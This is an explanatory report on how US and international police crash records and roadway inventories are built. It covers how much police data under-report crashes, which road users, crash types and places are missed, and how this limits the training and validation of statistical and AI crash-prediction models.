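# Police crash records and roadway inventories as a test of AI crash-prediction models: under-reporting and missing detail

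## How crash records, roadway inventories and crash-prediction models are made

A crash-prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how many crashes a road will have, how likely a crash is at a given place and time, or how badly a crash will injure people. Highway agencies use them to choose which roads to rebuild, and researchers use them to study what makes roads dangerous. Developers train most of these models on police crash reports joined to a roadway inventory, a database describing each stretch of road and junction. They then usually test the models on more records of the same kind.

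The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) compiles national crash figures for the United States. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives about 6.18 million police-reported crashes for that year. Crashes that killed someone numbered 36,297, and about 1.68 million more injured someone without killing anyone. The remaining 4.47 million, or 72 percent, were property-damage-only crashes, in which police recorded no injuries. The fatal figure is a full count, while the other two are estimates from a sample of police reports.

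### From the collision to the police report

Suppose a driver rolls into the back of a car waiting to turn into a driveway, cracking both bumpers and leaving the driver in front with a stiff neck. Whether this collision enters the crash data depends on a series of small decisions, most of them made by people with no interest in statistics.

The national files cover only crashes on a "trafficway", which NHTSA's *Glossary* (2025) defines as any road, street or highway open to the public by right or custom. A collision in a parking lot may not be counted, because NHTSA excludes private property that the public does not regularly use for transport, including some parts of parking lots and driveways.

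Next, someone has to report the crash to the police. State law sets a reporting threshold, the minimum injury or damage above which a crash must go on record. According to NHTSA's *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria*, this threshold often varies between states and between jurisdictions. After a minor collision, drivers may not know whether the repair bill will exceed the threshold, and they may exchange insurance details and leave. If they do call, the dispatcher may not send an officer to a collision without obvious injuries, and some police departments ask drivers to file their own report instead. Driver-filed reports would not enter NHTSA's national sample, because NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS)* (2023) requires a police signature on an official form.

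The reporting rate is the share of crashes of a given kind that enter the police data. NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026) states that police never hear of many crashes, most of which involve minor property damage and no significant injury. If so, the reporting rate rises with severity and is near its lowest for collisions that cause nothing worse than a stiff neck.

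### What the officer records

An officer who attends a crash fills in the state's crash report form. NHTSA first published model criteria for these forms in 1998 and released a sixth edition in 2024, but the criteria are voluntary, and states differ in their definitions, the number of fields and the choices each field offers. A developer who trains a model on one state's data therefore has to convert another state's data before running the model on it.

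For each person involved, the officer picks one of five injury codes. The scale takes its name, KABCO, from the codes.

| Code | Current name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K | Fatal injury | Death within 30 days of the crash |
| A | Suspected serious injury | A grave injury short of death, such as a broken limb |
| B | Suspected minor injury | A visible but less serious injury, such as a bruise |
| C | Possible injury | Pain, limping or nausea, with no wound in view |
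| O | No apparent injury | No sign of harm, and no complaint from the person |

Under the Massachusetts Crash Report Manual's *Injury Status*, a complaint of pain is enough for an injury code of C. A rear-end collision is therefore recorded as an injury crash if the driver in front mentions a stiff neck, but as a property-damage-only crash if she is too embarrassed to mention it or the pain starts the next morning. Under the federal *KABCO Definitions*, officers code injuries from the latest information they have when they complete the report. However, the Utah Highway Safety Office's *Injury Severity Levels from Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes and Harmful Event* requires the code to be changed to K if the person dies within 30 days.

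A KABCO code is an observer's judgment, made quickly and without medical tests, and it does not always agree with hospital records. The US Department of Transportation nonetheless uses code A to define a serious injury, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The wording of code A has changed from "incapacitating" to "suspected serious", so training data that covers many years may mix two definitions of the code.

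### State and national files

NHTSA says that, ideally, the state enters every report into a central database, checks it and corrects it where necessary. Most road-level models use this state file. The national files draw on it or on the underlying reports, and each keeps a different part of the data.

A crash enters the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of fatal crashes on public roads that began in 1975, if someone dies from it within 30 days. State analysts assemble each case from the police report and other sources, such as death certificates, coroners' reports, ambulance records and highway department data. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User's Manual, 1975-2023* (2025) lists more than 140 fields, including latitude, longitude and milepoint, which analysts can use to map a crash. NHTSA first counted 40,901 deaths for 2023 and later revised the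 figure to 41,025.

The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is the main national source on nonfatal crashes. In 2024, NHTSA drew its sample from 276 police jurisdictions at 60 sites and coded 51,658 reports, about one for every 120 police-reported crashes. Coders fill in about 120 fields using only the police report. When certain items are blank, NHTSA estimates them by regression and stores the estimates in separate columns, so a developer can train a model on either the officers' entries or the estimates.

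CRSS also deliberately over-samples severe crashes. Crashes that killed or incapacitated an occupant of a recent-model passenger vehicle make up 0.3 percent of police-reported crashes but 4 percent of the target sample. The catch-all group, which would include the bumper collision if both cars were at least five years old and nobody claimed an injury, makes up 42.4 percent of police-reported crashes but only 20 percent of the target sample. At those proportions, each record in the severe group represents roughly nine real crashes, and each record in the catch-all group represents about 250. NHTSA supplies weights to correct the imbalance. A model trained on the unweighted records would learn from a sample in which serious injuries are much more common than in the real crash population.

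NHTSA removes crash locations from the public CRSS files, so outside researchers cannot link the records to particular roads.

The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) covers fewer crashes in more detail. NHTSA's *Investigation-Based Crash Data Studies* (2022) describes how CISS investigators study the scene, assess the damage to the vehicles and interview the occupants. NHTSA also depends on the cooperation of hospitals, tow yards and repair shops. In 2024, NHTSA selected 6,132 crashes for CISS, of which 5,290 were eligible. To qualify, a crash must involve a towed passenger vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist whom the police recorded as killed or visibly injured. Because CISS also starts from police reports, it cannot include crashes the police don't know about.

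### Attaching a crash to a road

A roadway inventory divides the network into segments, stretches of road that the agency treats as single units. It lists each segment's features, such as lanes, surface, speed limit and traffic control. The Model Inventory of Roadway Elements (MIRE) is a federal list of recommended features to record. Someone must match each crash to its segment before a model can learn how road features relate to crashes.

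Crashes can be matched to road segments by route and milepost. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Washington State record that places a crash on route 167 at milepost 5.39. If an inventory lists each segment by route, starting milepost and ending milepost, software only has to find the segment of route 167 that contains milepost 5.39. It then adds that segment's features to the crash record, in this case an asphalt surface, a 35 mph speed limit, no median and average traffic of 28,000 vehicles a day.

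The alternative is to match the latitude and longitude in the report to the nearest road on a digital map. This works on streets without mileposts, but an error of a few yards can place a freeway crash on the frontage road beside it, and at a junction the nearest line may be the cross street. An officer who rounds a milepost to the nearest half mile can also put the crash several short segments away.

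The inventory, or a traffic file joined to it, also supplies exposure, the amount of travel during which a crash could happen. NHTSA calculates annual vehicle-miles by multiplying average daily traffic by the segment's length in miles and the number of days in the year. A half-mile segment carrying 10,000 vehicles a day has 10,000 × 0.5 × 365, or 1.825 million, vehicle-miles a year. Without this figure, a busy road with a low crash rate can look as safe as a quiet road with a high one, because both may have the same number of crashes.

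### What the models predict

Crash-prediction models differ mainly in what one row of their data stands for.

In a count model, each row of data covers one road segment or junction over a period, usually a year, and the model estimates the expected number of crashes there. Agencies want the expected number because the observed number varies by chance. *Artificial Intelligence in Proactive Road Infrastructure Safety Management*, a 2021 report from the International Transport Forum, describes how this variation misleads agencies. An agency rebuilds a site after a bad year, the count drops, and the agency credits the rebuilding, although much of the drop would have happened anyway as the count returned to its usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

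A short-term risk model estimates the probability of a crash at each place in each hour from conditions such as speed, traffic and weather. Nearly all of these place-hours contain no crash. Police don't file reports for hours without crashes, so the developer typically enters a zero wherever there is no police report. If the two drivers in the example swapped details and left, the training data shows no crash for that place and hour.

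A severity model estimates how severe the injury will be given that a crash has occurred, normally as a KABCO code. It does not estimate how likely a crash is. Its data include only crashes that the police recorded, so its estimates may not apply to unrecorded crashes if the two groups differ.

Researchers have applied machine learning to all of these tasks. The bibliography of the National Academies' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Enhance Safety Analysis* (2025) lists studies that use support vector machines for crash counts and for injury severity, and neural networks for real-time risk on arterial roads.

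### The standard count model

The usual statistical model for counts is still a good place to start, because every part of it has a plain meaning:

*Y* ~ negative binomial(*μ*, *α*), with *μ* = traffic × length × rate

Here *Y* is the number of police-reported crashes on a segment in a year, and *μ* is its mean, the number to expect over many similar years. Traffic is the number of vehicles in the year and length is in miles, so their product is exposure. The rate is the number of police-reported crashes per vehicle-mile, and it is the part the model has to learn. Modelers commonly write it as exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …), where each *x* is a feature from the inventory. Each feature then multiplies the rate: if a wide shoulder has a coefficient of −0.2, it multiplies the rate by about 0.82. (Many modelers also raise traffic to a power estimated from the data, since crashes need not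 double when traffic does.)

Dividing the national total of 6.18 million crashes by the 3.29 trillion vehicle-miles that NHTSA reports for 2024 gives about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million vehicle-miles. At that rate, the half-mile segment above would average about 3.4 crashes a year.

The remaining symbol, *α*, describes how widely counts scatter around the mean. The simpler Poisson distribution sets the variance equal to *μ*, but real crash counts usually vary more than that, so the negative binomial sets it to *μ* + *αμ*². If *α* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a segment with a mean of 3.4 crashes a year has a variance of about 9 and a 14 percent chance of a year with no crashes, compared with 3 percent under the Poisson. An inventory with little detail tends to raise *α*, because segments with identical entries can differ in ways it omits, such as a blind driveway,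 and those differences add to the scatter.

Software fits the model by searching for the coefficients and the *α* that make the recorded counts most probable. Crashes missing from the file do not enter this calculation.

### What machine learning changes

Machine-learning models replace the fixed formula for the rate with decision trees or neural networks, which find curved relationships and combinations of inputs that the modeler did not specify. They can also use many more inputs. The International Transport Forum pointed to road features extracted from images by computer vision and to vehicle data on speed and emergency braking. Richer inputs allow predictions for smaller units, down to a short stretch of road in a single hour, but the target column usually stays the same.

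To build the language model TrafficSafe, Zhao and colleagues took 58,903 crash records from Washington and Illinois for 2022, added information from satellite images, and rewrote each case as a few hundred words of text. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight language model, to predict the number of people injured, the type of crash, or the severity. The five severity levels, from no apparent injury to fatal, are the KABCO levels with different names.

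The comparison used the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the cases in a category and wrongly places fewer other cases in it. TrafficSafe improved on the conventional methods by 41.7 percent on average. For crash severity in Washington, its best score was 0.644, against 0.549 for the best conventional method.

That gain is real, but the score measures how well the model can recover the officer's injury code from the rest of the file, not how well it forecasts. The text for the crash on route 167 mentions that a driver wore no seat belt and was thrown from the vehicle. Nobody knows before the crash that the driver will be thrown out, and that detail strongly suggests the correct answer, a serious injury.

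### What validation means

Validation means checking a model's predictions against evidence not used to fit it. The most common method is to hold back some of the data to catch overfitting, where a model fits its training records so closely that it predicts new ones poorly. Zhao and colleagues put 70 percent of their records into a training set, 15 percent into a set for making choices during development (confusingly called the validation set in machine learning) and 15 percent into a final test set.

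Testing a model on a later year or a different state is harder than testing it on a random split of the data, because a random split can put crashes from the same road and month in both the training and test sets. When Zhao and colleagues tested the smaller model, trained on Illinois data, on records from North Carolina and Maine, its F1-score for severity fell from 0.571 to 0.487 and 0.493, respectively. They describe the results across all tasks as closely matching those for Illinois, which seems too favorable, at least for severity.

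All of these tests still compare the model's predictions with police records. If the drivers with the cracked bumpers never called the police, their collision is missing from both the training set and the test set, and a model that predicts no crash there is scored as correct. A good score on held-out records is evidence that a model predicts what the police will record. Agencies and developers often want to make broader claims, such as that one road is more dangerous than another, or that a driverless car crashes less often than a human driver would. Which of these claims can police records check?

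## Estimating how many crashes the police data miss, and which ones

The effect of under-reporting on a crash-prediction model depends on how many crashes the police records miss and whether those crashes resemble the recorded ones. If the police missed a random half of all crashes, a model trained on their reports would predict about half the true count for every road, but it would still rank the roads in roughly the right order. If they mostly missed crashes involving cyclists, or collisions on quiet residential streets, the ranking would be wrong too.

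Researchers estimate how many crashes police records miss by comparing them with a second source, such as household interviews, insurance claims or hospital records. These sources are also incomplete. Estimates of the share of US crashes missing from police data range from under a third to over four-fifths, largely because the methods count different things.

### Household surveys

NHTSA has sponsored two telephone surveys that asked people about their recent crashes and whether the police had made a report. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) gives the results of the second. In late 2009 and early 2010, interviewers screened 32,734 people aged 16 or over and collected details of 2,299 crashes from the previous 12 months. Respondents said 697 of these crashes had no police report, and for another 47 they did not know or would not answer.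 After weighting the sample to match the population, NHTSA estimated that 29.3 percent of crashes were unreported, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 26.7 to 31.9 percent.

The share was 35.6 percent for property-damage-only crashes and 15.4 percent for crashes that injured the respondent. For injured pedestrians it was 49.1 percent, but that figure comes from only 53 people, and its interval runs from 30 to 68 percent.

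Just over half of respondents said nobody had reported the crash because the damage was not serious enough. The median repair bill was $762 for unreported crashes and about $2,000 for reported ones. Only seven people cited a lack of insurance, and one cited fear of arrest. NHTSA suspects that others had such reasons but did not disclose them.

About 40 percent of the unreported property-damage-only crashes happened in parking lots or driveways, and many of those would not belong in the national crash files even if someone had reported them. Counting only crashes on roads, streets and highways lowers the unreported share of property-damage-only crashes from 36 percent to about 27 percent. The lower figure is the relevant one for a developer predicting crashes on road segments.

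The survey's figures may also be too low. NHTSA did not check the 2010 answers against police files, but the researchers who ran the first survey, in 1981, did. They found almost no police reports for crashes that people had called unreported, but they also failed to find reports for about half of the crashes that people said had been reported. Some of those reports may have been lost in filing, but a driver who sees an officer take notes may also wrongly assume that a report will follow. If one in five of the "reported" crashes in the 2010 survey had no report on file, the share of crashes missing from police data would rise from 29 to 43 percent.

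People also forget minor collisions, and the 2010 interviewers asked about a whole year, while the 1981 team asked about four months. NHTSA calculated a response rate of only 37 percent for the screening questions and 15 percent for the crash interviews.

NHTSA gives the 1981 result as 47 percent unreported. The raw counts were 264 unreported crashes and 215 reported ones, or 55 percent unreported, so the 47 percent is presumably weighted. The drop from 47 to 29 percent does not show that reporting improved, because the two surveys used different methods. Unlike the 2010 team, the 1981 team interviewed every driver in a household, left out crashes away from the roadway and included drivers whose empty cars had been hit.

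### Insurance claims and NHTSA's national estimate

NHTSA's most recent national estimate is much higher than its survey result. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that 14.2 million crashes occurred in 2019 and that 7.5 million of them, or 53.2 percent, were missing from police reports. They grouped injuries by MAIS, the severity of a person's worst injury on a medical scale from 0 (no injury) through 1 (minor) to 6 (nearly always fatal).

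| Group | Share missing from police reports, 2019 |
|---|---|
| **Crashes** | |
| Property-damage-only | 59.7% |
| Injury | 31.9% |
| Fatal | 0% |
| **People in injury crashes** | |
| Uninjured (MAIS 0) | 48.1% |
| Minor injury (MAIS 1) | 33.9% |
| Moderate injury (MAIS 2) | 27.2% |
| Serious injury (MAIS 3) | 6.3% |
| Severe or critical injury (MAIS 4 and 5) | 0% |
| Killed | 0% |

The figure for property-damage-only crashes comes largely from insurance data. Insurers had received far more claims for vehicles whose owners were unhurt than either the police data or the telephone survey implied, and the NHTSA analysts trusted the claims more. This makes sense because a driver with a cracked bumper may never call the police but will probably want someone to pay for the repair. The analysts estimated that 11.5 million of the 19.3 million vehicles damaged in property-damage-only crashes never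 appeared in a police report.

Insurance claims also miss some crashes. In the telephone survey, drivers had not told an insurer about 21 percent of property-damage-only crashes. Claims also include collisions in parking lots, which inflate the total if the aim is to count crashes on roads. The rate predates the 2023 report, which takes its method and the missing share of about 60 percent from *The Economic and Societal Impact Of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2015).

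The injury figure rose from 24 to 32 percent between the two editions because the method changed, not because people reported less to the police. The earlier estimate drew on the telephone survey and counted injuries only to the person on the phone. For the 2023 edition, Blincoe and colleagues added the vehicle's other injured occupants from the same answers, which multiplied the number of injuries by 1.51. Applying that factor to 24 unreported cases for every 76 reported ones gives 36 for every 76, or about 32 percent.

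Most of the gap between the survey's 29 percent and the cost report's 53 percent therefore comes from property-damage-only crashes. The survey figure depends on what drivers remember and whether they think a report exists. The cost report compares claims with the reports police filed, and officers who hear of a crash may file nothing if the damage falls below the reporting threshold. If the cost report's rates held in 2024, there were about 7.4 million crashes without a police report, in addition to the 6.18 million with one.

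The zeros for severe and critical injuries are less certain than the zero for deaths. NHTSA took its profile of unreported injuries from the telephone survey, in which only 77 people described an unreported injury crash. A sample that small would probably contain no critical injuries even if some go unreported. Blincoe and colleagues themselves note that hospitals treat far more motorcyclists, pedestrians and cyclists than the police data suggest. *Equitable Estimation of Accurate High-Injury Networks (HINs) for Vulnerable Road Users*, a review by Pande, Majumdar and Kantorowski (2026), reports that adding ambulance and hospital data raised the number of known serious injuries by 30 to 60 percent in pilot projects in California, Kentucky and Utah. Some of that increase may be people whom the police recorded as less badly hurt, so it does not directly measure how many crashes are missing.

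### Cameras and roadside observers

In-car cameras record crashes without relying on drivers' memories. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech put cameras in the vehicles of 109 drivers in and around Northern Virginia and collected data on more than 2 million vehicle-miles. They observed 82 crashes, of which 67 (82 percent) had no police report.

This is the highest of the US estimates, but NHTSA notes that 49 of the 82 events were low-force contacts, such as running over a curb or a small animal, and that few if any would have qualified for a police report. If none of the 49 was reported, dropping them leaves 18 unreported crashes and 15 reported ones, so the missing share falls to 55 percent, close to the cost report's 53 percent. But with only 33 crashes, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, and the drivers all came from one metropolitan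 area.

People can record crashes instead of cameras where a road is short enough to watch. For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, Khadka, Parkin and colleagues (2022) trained six shopkeepers whose shops overlooked a busy highway to fill in a form for every crash they saw or heard about. In a year the shopkeepers recorded 110 crashes. The police recorded 23, including 16 that matched crashes on the shopkeepers' forms. The two lists together held 117 crashes, so the police reporting rate was 19.7 percent overall, and it was 11.6 percent for property-damage-only crashes.

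The shopkeepers also noted that the police came to 46 of the crashes, but 33 of those were not in the police records. The researchers suspect that many drivers settled the matter between themselves. A call to the police, or even a visit from them, was poor evidence here that a record existed, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that rely on drivers' answers. The sites were all known danger spots on one highway, though, so the rates may not hold for the rest of Nepal or for other countries.

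### Matching police and hospital records

Record linkage is the most common method for estimating how many injuries the police data miss. Researchers compare police and hospital lists of casualties to find pairs of records that describe the same person. This is fairly easy if both lists contain names, but often they don't, and researchers have to compare details such as age, sex, road-user type and crash date. In probabilistic linkage, each pair gets a score based on how well the details agree, and an agreement that would rarely happen by chance counts for more. The share of hospital casualties with a police match is an estimate of the reporting rate.

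*Road crash casualties in France* (Amoros, Martin and Laumon, 2005) linked police data for the Rhône, a county of 1.6 million people that includes Lyon, to the county's road trauma registry. The police had recorded 37.7 percent of the 59,714 casualties in the full linkage, according to *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of Texas crash narratives that reviews this literature. After adjusting for other characteristics of the casualties and crashes, people with slight injuries were about a third as likely to be in the police data as people with severe ones.

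*Piecing the puzzle together* (Watson, 2014) linked police and health data in Queensland, Australia, to improve the monitoring of road injuries. Rafe and Das report that a 2015 paper by Watson and colleagues found no matching police record for roughly two-thirds of road-crash injuries. In New Zealand, Alsop and Langley linked hospital and police records in 2001 and found that police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital. Counting only admissions excludes people who were treated without being admitted, which may explain part of the difference between the countries. Among admitted patients, the reporting rate varied with age, injury severity and length of stay.

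How researchers define a casualty can change the estimate of missed crashes more than police reporting habits do. *How serious are they?* applied five definitions of a serious road-crash injury to linked Queensland data for 2009. The counts ranged from 670 to 10,650, and cyclists, pedestrians and other vulnerable road users became more prominent as the definition became more precise. A reporting rate for "serious injuries" therefore means little unless the reader knows how they were defined.

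Failed matches are another weakness of linking police and hospital records. If a clerk types the wrong date, one casualty can be counted as two people, and the hospital record looks like an unreported injury. Rafe and Das cite a meta-analysis of 54 linkage studies in which match rates varied widely, and age, sex, crash type and even road geometry predicted whether a record would be matched. This makes it hard to tell whether the police are missing a group or its records are just hard to match.

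Linkage also has a major limitation for road-level models because hospitals usually don't record where patients crashed. Watson told PHRN, an Australian network for health data linkage, that when a crash had not been reported to the police, researchers might know roughly where the patient lived and which hospital treated them, but had "no idea where the crash occurred". Queensland has since begun collecting locations from its ambulance service. Without such location data, a developer might learn from linkage that a city's police data are missing 500 injuries, but couldn't assign them to road segments.

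### Capture–recapture

Linkage counts the people on the hospital list whom the police missed. It does not directly count people on neither list, such as a cyclist who goes home with a sprained wrist. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, relies on an assumption to estimate how many such people there are.

Suppose the police know of 600 casualties in a city, the hospitals know of 500, and 300 people are on both lists. The police therefore know of 300 of the hospitals' 500 patients, or 60 percent. If they know of the same share of everyone else, their 600 casualties are 60 percent of the total:

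total = (police × hospital) ÷ both = (600 × 500) ÷ 300 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 600 + 500 − 300, or 800, different people, which leaves 200 on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, and that everyone has a similar chance of being on each list. Rafe and Das describe these as the two assumptions that fail most often. They tend to fail in crash data because serious injuries bring both police and ambulances to the scene. The table shows an invented city with the same lists as before. All 200 seriously injured people are on both lists. Of the 1,200 people with slight injuries, the police record one in three and the hospitals one in four, independently of each other.

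| Injury | True total | Police | Hospital | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Slight | 1,200 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| All | 1,400 | 600 | 500 | 300 | 600 |

The formula still gives 1,000, but the true total is 1,400, and 600 people are on neither list instead of 200. The serious cases increase the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. The police reporting rate appears to be 60 percent but is 43 percent.

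Researchers can correct this error by applying the formula to each group separately. For slight injuries it gives (400 × 300) ÷ 100, or 1,200, which is correct. But researchers can only separate groups they can identify in both lists. If drunk cyclists avoid both the police and the hospital, and neither list records who had been drinking, the total will still be too low.

Failed matches also distort the estimate, but they raise it. If the linkage finds only 250 of the 300 people on both lists, the formula gives 1,200 casualties instead of 1,000. The two errors can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

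In *Actual incidences of road casualties, and their injury severity*, Amoros, Martin and colleagues used capture–recapture on the Rhône data to calculate correction factors for the French police figures. They adjusted for characteristics that affect reporting before applying the factors to the whole country. They estimated that there were 400,200 nonfatal injuries in 2004, compared with the 108,727 that the police recorded. From 1996 to 2004, they estimated that the rate of all injuries was 3.4 times the police figure and the rate of serious injuries was 2.2 times. These multiples imply that the police recorded about 29 percent of all injuries and fewer than half of the serious ones.

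Such an estimate is hard to check because there is no record of the people missing from both lists to compare it with. Later hospital data do at least suggest that police records miss many serious injuries. *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* gives about 100,000 admissions a year between 2010 and 2017, while police figures for the same period ranged from 26,000 to 30,000.

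A third list provides some protection, because researchers can then check whether any two lists overlap more than chance would predict. Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues (2025) linked police reports, hospital records and insurance claims for serious injuries in British Columbia to measure the selection bias in each.

In poorer countries, capture–recapture studies have also cast doubt on police counts of road deaths. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* estimates that Bamako, the capital of Mali, had about twice as many road deaths in 2012 as the police recorded. A developer can justify treating police records of fatal crashes as complete in the United States or France, but not everywhere.

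### Which road users and crashes are missing

Severity is the strongest pattern in these studies, but it does not explain all of the differences in reporting. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* (Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig, 2017) examined everyone treated for a vehicle-related injury in 2013 at the only hospital serving the area around Umeå, or at its clinic. Of the 767 people injured in public traffic areas, the police had recorded 232, or 30 percent. They had recorded 61 percent of the car occupants but 8 percent of the cyclists, even though a third of the cyclists had injuries rated moderate or worse, compared with 9 percent of the car occupants.

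The 8 percent figure gives little idea of how often the police miss collisions between cars and bicycles, the kind of crash that most crash-prediction models try to predict. Of the 580 cyclists in the study, only 29 had collided with a four-wheeled motor vehicle. Most of the others had fallen, or had hit an obstacle or another bicycle, and 88 of the 580 blamed an icy road. A city deciding which bike paths to clear of ice should count these injuries, but they would not be in a dataset of motor-vehicle crashes even if every cyclist had called the police.

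Police records elsewhere also miss many injured cyclists. In Hong Kong, reporting rates for crashes that required hospital care were between 57 and 60 percent, but only about a third for cyclists and for children, according to Rafe and Das. *Understanding traffic crash under-reporting*, by Janstrup, Kaplan and colleagues, compared police and hospital records for the Danish province of Funen, where cyclists also had the largest gap, according to Pande and colleagues. The National Academies review found that motorcyclists and cyclists had the lowest reporting rates. In Umeå, however, the police had recorded 12 of the 19 motorcyclists injured on public roads, about the same rate as for car occupants.

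Results for pedestrians are less consistent. About half of the injured pedestrians in the US telephone survey had no police report, while in Umeå the police recorded pedestrians almost as often as car occupants. In Nepal, 44 percent of crashes between a vehicle and a vulnerable road user were reported, compared with 18 percent of crashes between two vehicles. Khadka and colleagues suggest that the Nepalese police look for an offender when there is a victim, which might explain the difference. Borrowing a correction factor for pedestrians from another country would therefore be risky.

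Single-vehicle crashes are missing more consistently. A driver who slides into a ditch has no other driver to exchange details with, and often no one who wants a police report for an insurance claim. In the US survey, 39 percent of unreported property-damage-only crashes involved one vehicle, compared with 15 percent of reported ones. The Nepalese police had recorded one of 26 single-vehicle crashes. In the 1981 US survey, reporting was also lower on weekends and between midnight and 4 a.m. A model trained on police data could underestimate the danger of a rural bend where single cars run off the road at night, even if it predicts rear-end collisions at traffic lights quite well.

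### Which streets and neighborhoods are missing

Many US cities choose streets for safety work using a high-injury network, a map of the roads where fatal and serious crashes are concentrated, usually based on police data. Pande and colleagues tested what police data leave out by mapping 2023 bicycle and pedestrian crashes from ambulance records and from police reports in San Luis Obispo, a Californian university city of about 45,000 people.

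The police and ambulance maps highlighted different places. Ambulance crews had attended many crashes on and around the university campus that did not appear in the police data. The police map showed more crashes on the wide commercial roads near the shopping areas, and it included some downtown crashes that the ambulance data lacked. A city that relied on the police map would probably spend its money on the shopping roads and downtown, and overlook the edge of the campus. Adding the ambulance data would change the map, but using the ambulance data alone would miss some crashes that the police recorded.

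The researchers compared heatmaps by area and did not link individual crashes. Their work therefore shows that the sources differ on where the danger is, but it gives no reporting rate for any street. Ambulance data also include only crashes for which someone called an ambulance.

In San Francisco, researchers collected 911 calls about traffic collisions from PulsePoint, an app that publishes live emergency calls, and looked for each one in the city's crash database. A substantial share of the calls had no match. Matches were more common in dense central districts such as the Mission and the Tenderloin than in residential ones such as the Richmond and Bayview. Income and racial composition made no statistically significant difference to the match rate once a statistical model included factors such as population density and the time of the call.

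This is useful evidence that reporting varies within a city, but an unmatched call is not necessarily a missing crash. The city's public data cover crashes that caused injuries, so some unmatched calls may have been about collisions without injuries. If such collisions are more common in the residential districts, that alone would lower the match rate there.

Jain's *Underreported crashes are a barrier to making streets safer* describes a different result from Washington, D.C., where Charlotte Jackson, a safety advocate and data scientist, listened to six weeks of 911 calls on a police scanner and compared them with the police database. About 30 percent of car crashes involving a cyclist or pedestrian were missing from the database, compared with 10 percent of crashes involving only cars. In predominantly Black neighborhoods, the missing share approached 40 percent. (Jackson's team later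 helped to collect the San Francisco calls.) Six weeks of calls in one city is a small sample once divided by neighborhood and type of crash, and the comparison has the same weakness as the San Francisco one. The 40 percent figure justifies further investigation but is too uncertain to build into a model.

Results on the race or ethnicity of the people involved are also mixed. In the 2010 telephone survey, 72 percent of Hispanic respondents with medical costs from a crash said that the police had a report, compared with 91 percent of non-Hispanic respondents. But NHTSA tested many subgroups and listed only the significant results, a few of which would be expected by chance. It found no significant difference by income. Alsop and Langley found no difference by ethnicity among hospital patients in New Zealand. Jain cites an assessment in San Francisco that found significant numbers of Black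 victims missing from the police data. This does not necessarily contradict the later study of 911 calls, because that study used the racial makeup of the area around each crash and had no information on who was hurt. A Black pedestrian injured downtown would count towards the downtown area's figures, even if few Black people lived there.

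## Checking whether reporting differs between places and years

A developer who pools records from several states or many years gets more crashes to train on, but also mixes different reporting rules. A model can then mistake a rule for a difference in danger, because the records contain only the product of the two:

police-reported crashes per mile = all crashes per mile × reporting rate

Suppose two states have equally dangerous roads, but police record 60 percent of crashes in the first and 30 percent in the second. If wide shoulders are common only in the second state, a model with no column for the state will wrongly predict that wide shoulders reduce crashes. If all the wide shoulders were in the second state and all the narrow ones in the first, the standard count model would give wide shoulders a coefficient of about −0.69, which halves the predicted rate. Held-out records from the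 same two states would not expose the mistake, because they contain the same difference in reporting.

Adding a column for the state helps if both states have both kinds of shoulder. But the coefficient for the state combines differences in law, police practice and real danger, and it cannot account for a state that changes its rules partway through the data. The *Highway Safety Manual* (2009), a US reference work for engineers, warns that differences in reporting cause particular trouble when analysts build a model from several jurisdictions' data or apply one jurisdiction's model to another.

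### Damage thresholds by state

For their 2023 report, Blincoe and colleagues collected the states' reporting thresholds for property-damage-only crashes from state transportation departments.

| Threshold | States |
|---|---|
| $300 | Arizona |
| $500 | Alabama, Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, New Jersey, New Mexico, Oklahoma |
| $750 | Nevada |
| $1,000 | Arkansas, California, Connecticut, Kansas, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Rhode Island, South Carolina, South Dakota, Texas, Washington, West Virginia, Wisconsin, Wyoming |
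| $1,500 | Idaho, Illinois, Iowa, New York, Tennessee, Virginia |
| $2,000 | Alaska |
| $2,500 | Oregon, Utah |
| $3,000 | Hawaii, Vermont |
| Towed vehicle | Pennsylvania |
| "Not required" | Colorado, District of Columbia, Indiana, Maryland |

A collision that causes $2,000 of damage is well above the reporting threshold in Kentucky but below it in Utah. The "not required" entries could mean either that nobody has to report property-damage-only crashes or that there is no minimum amount.

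Several entries are out of date. North Dakota's threshold has been $4,000 since the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1065* (2019), and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 255* (2025) doubled Virginia's to $3,000. Wyoming dropped its dollar amount in July 2025. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *House Bill No. HB0025* (2025), drivers in a crash without injuries need to notify the police only if a vehicle is too damaged to drive normally and safely. The Iowa Legislature's *H.F. 904* proposed raising Iowa's threshold to $7,500, and a bill in the Texas Legislature proposed a test like Wyoming's. Anyone using recent data from Iowa or Texas should check whether these bills passed. For older data, the developer needs the threshold in force on the date of each crash.

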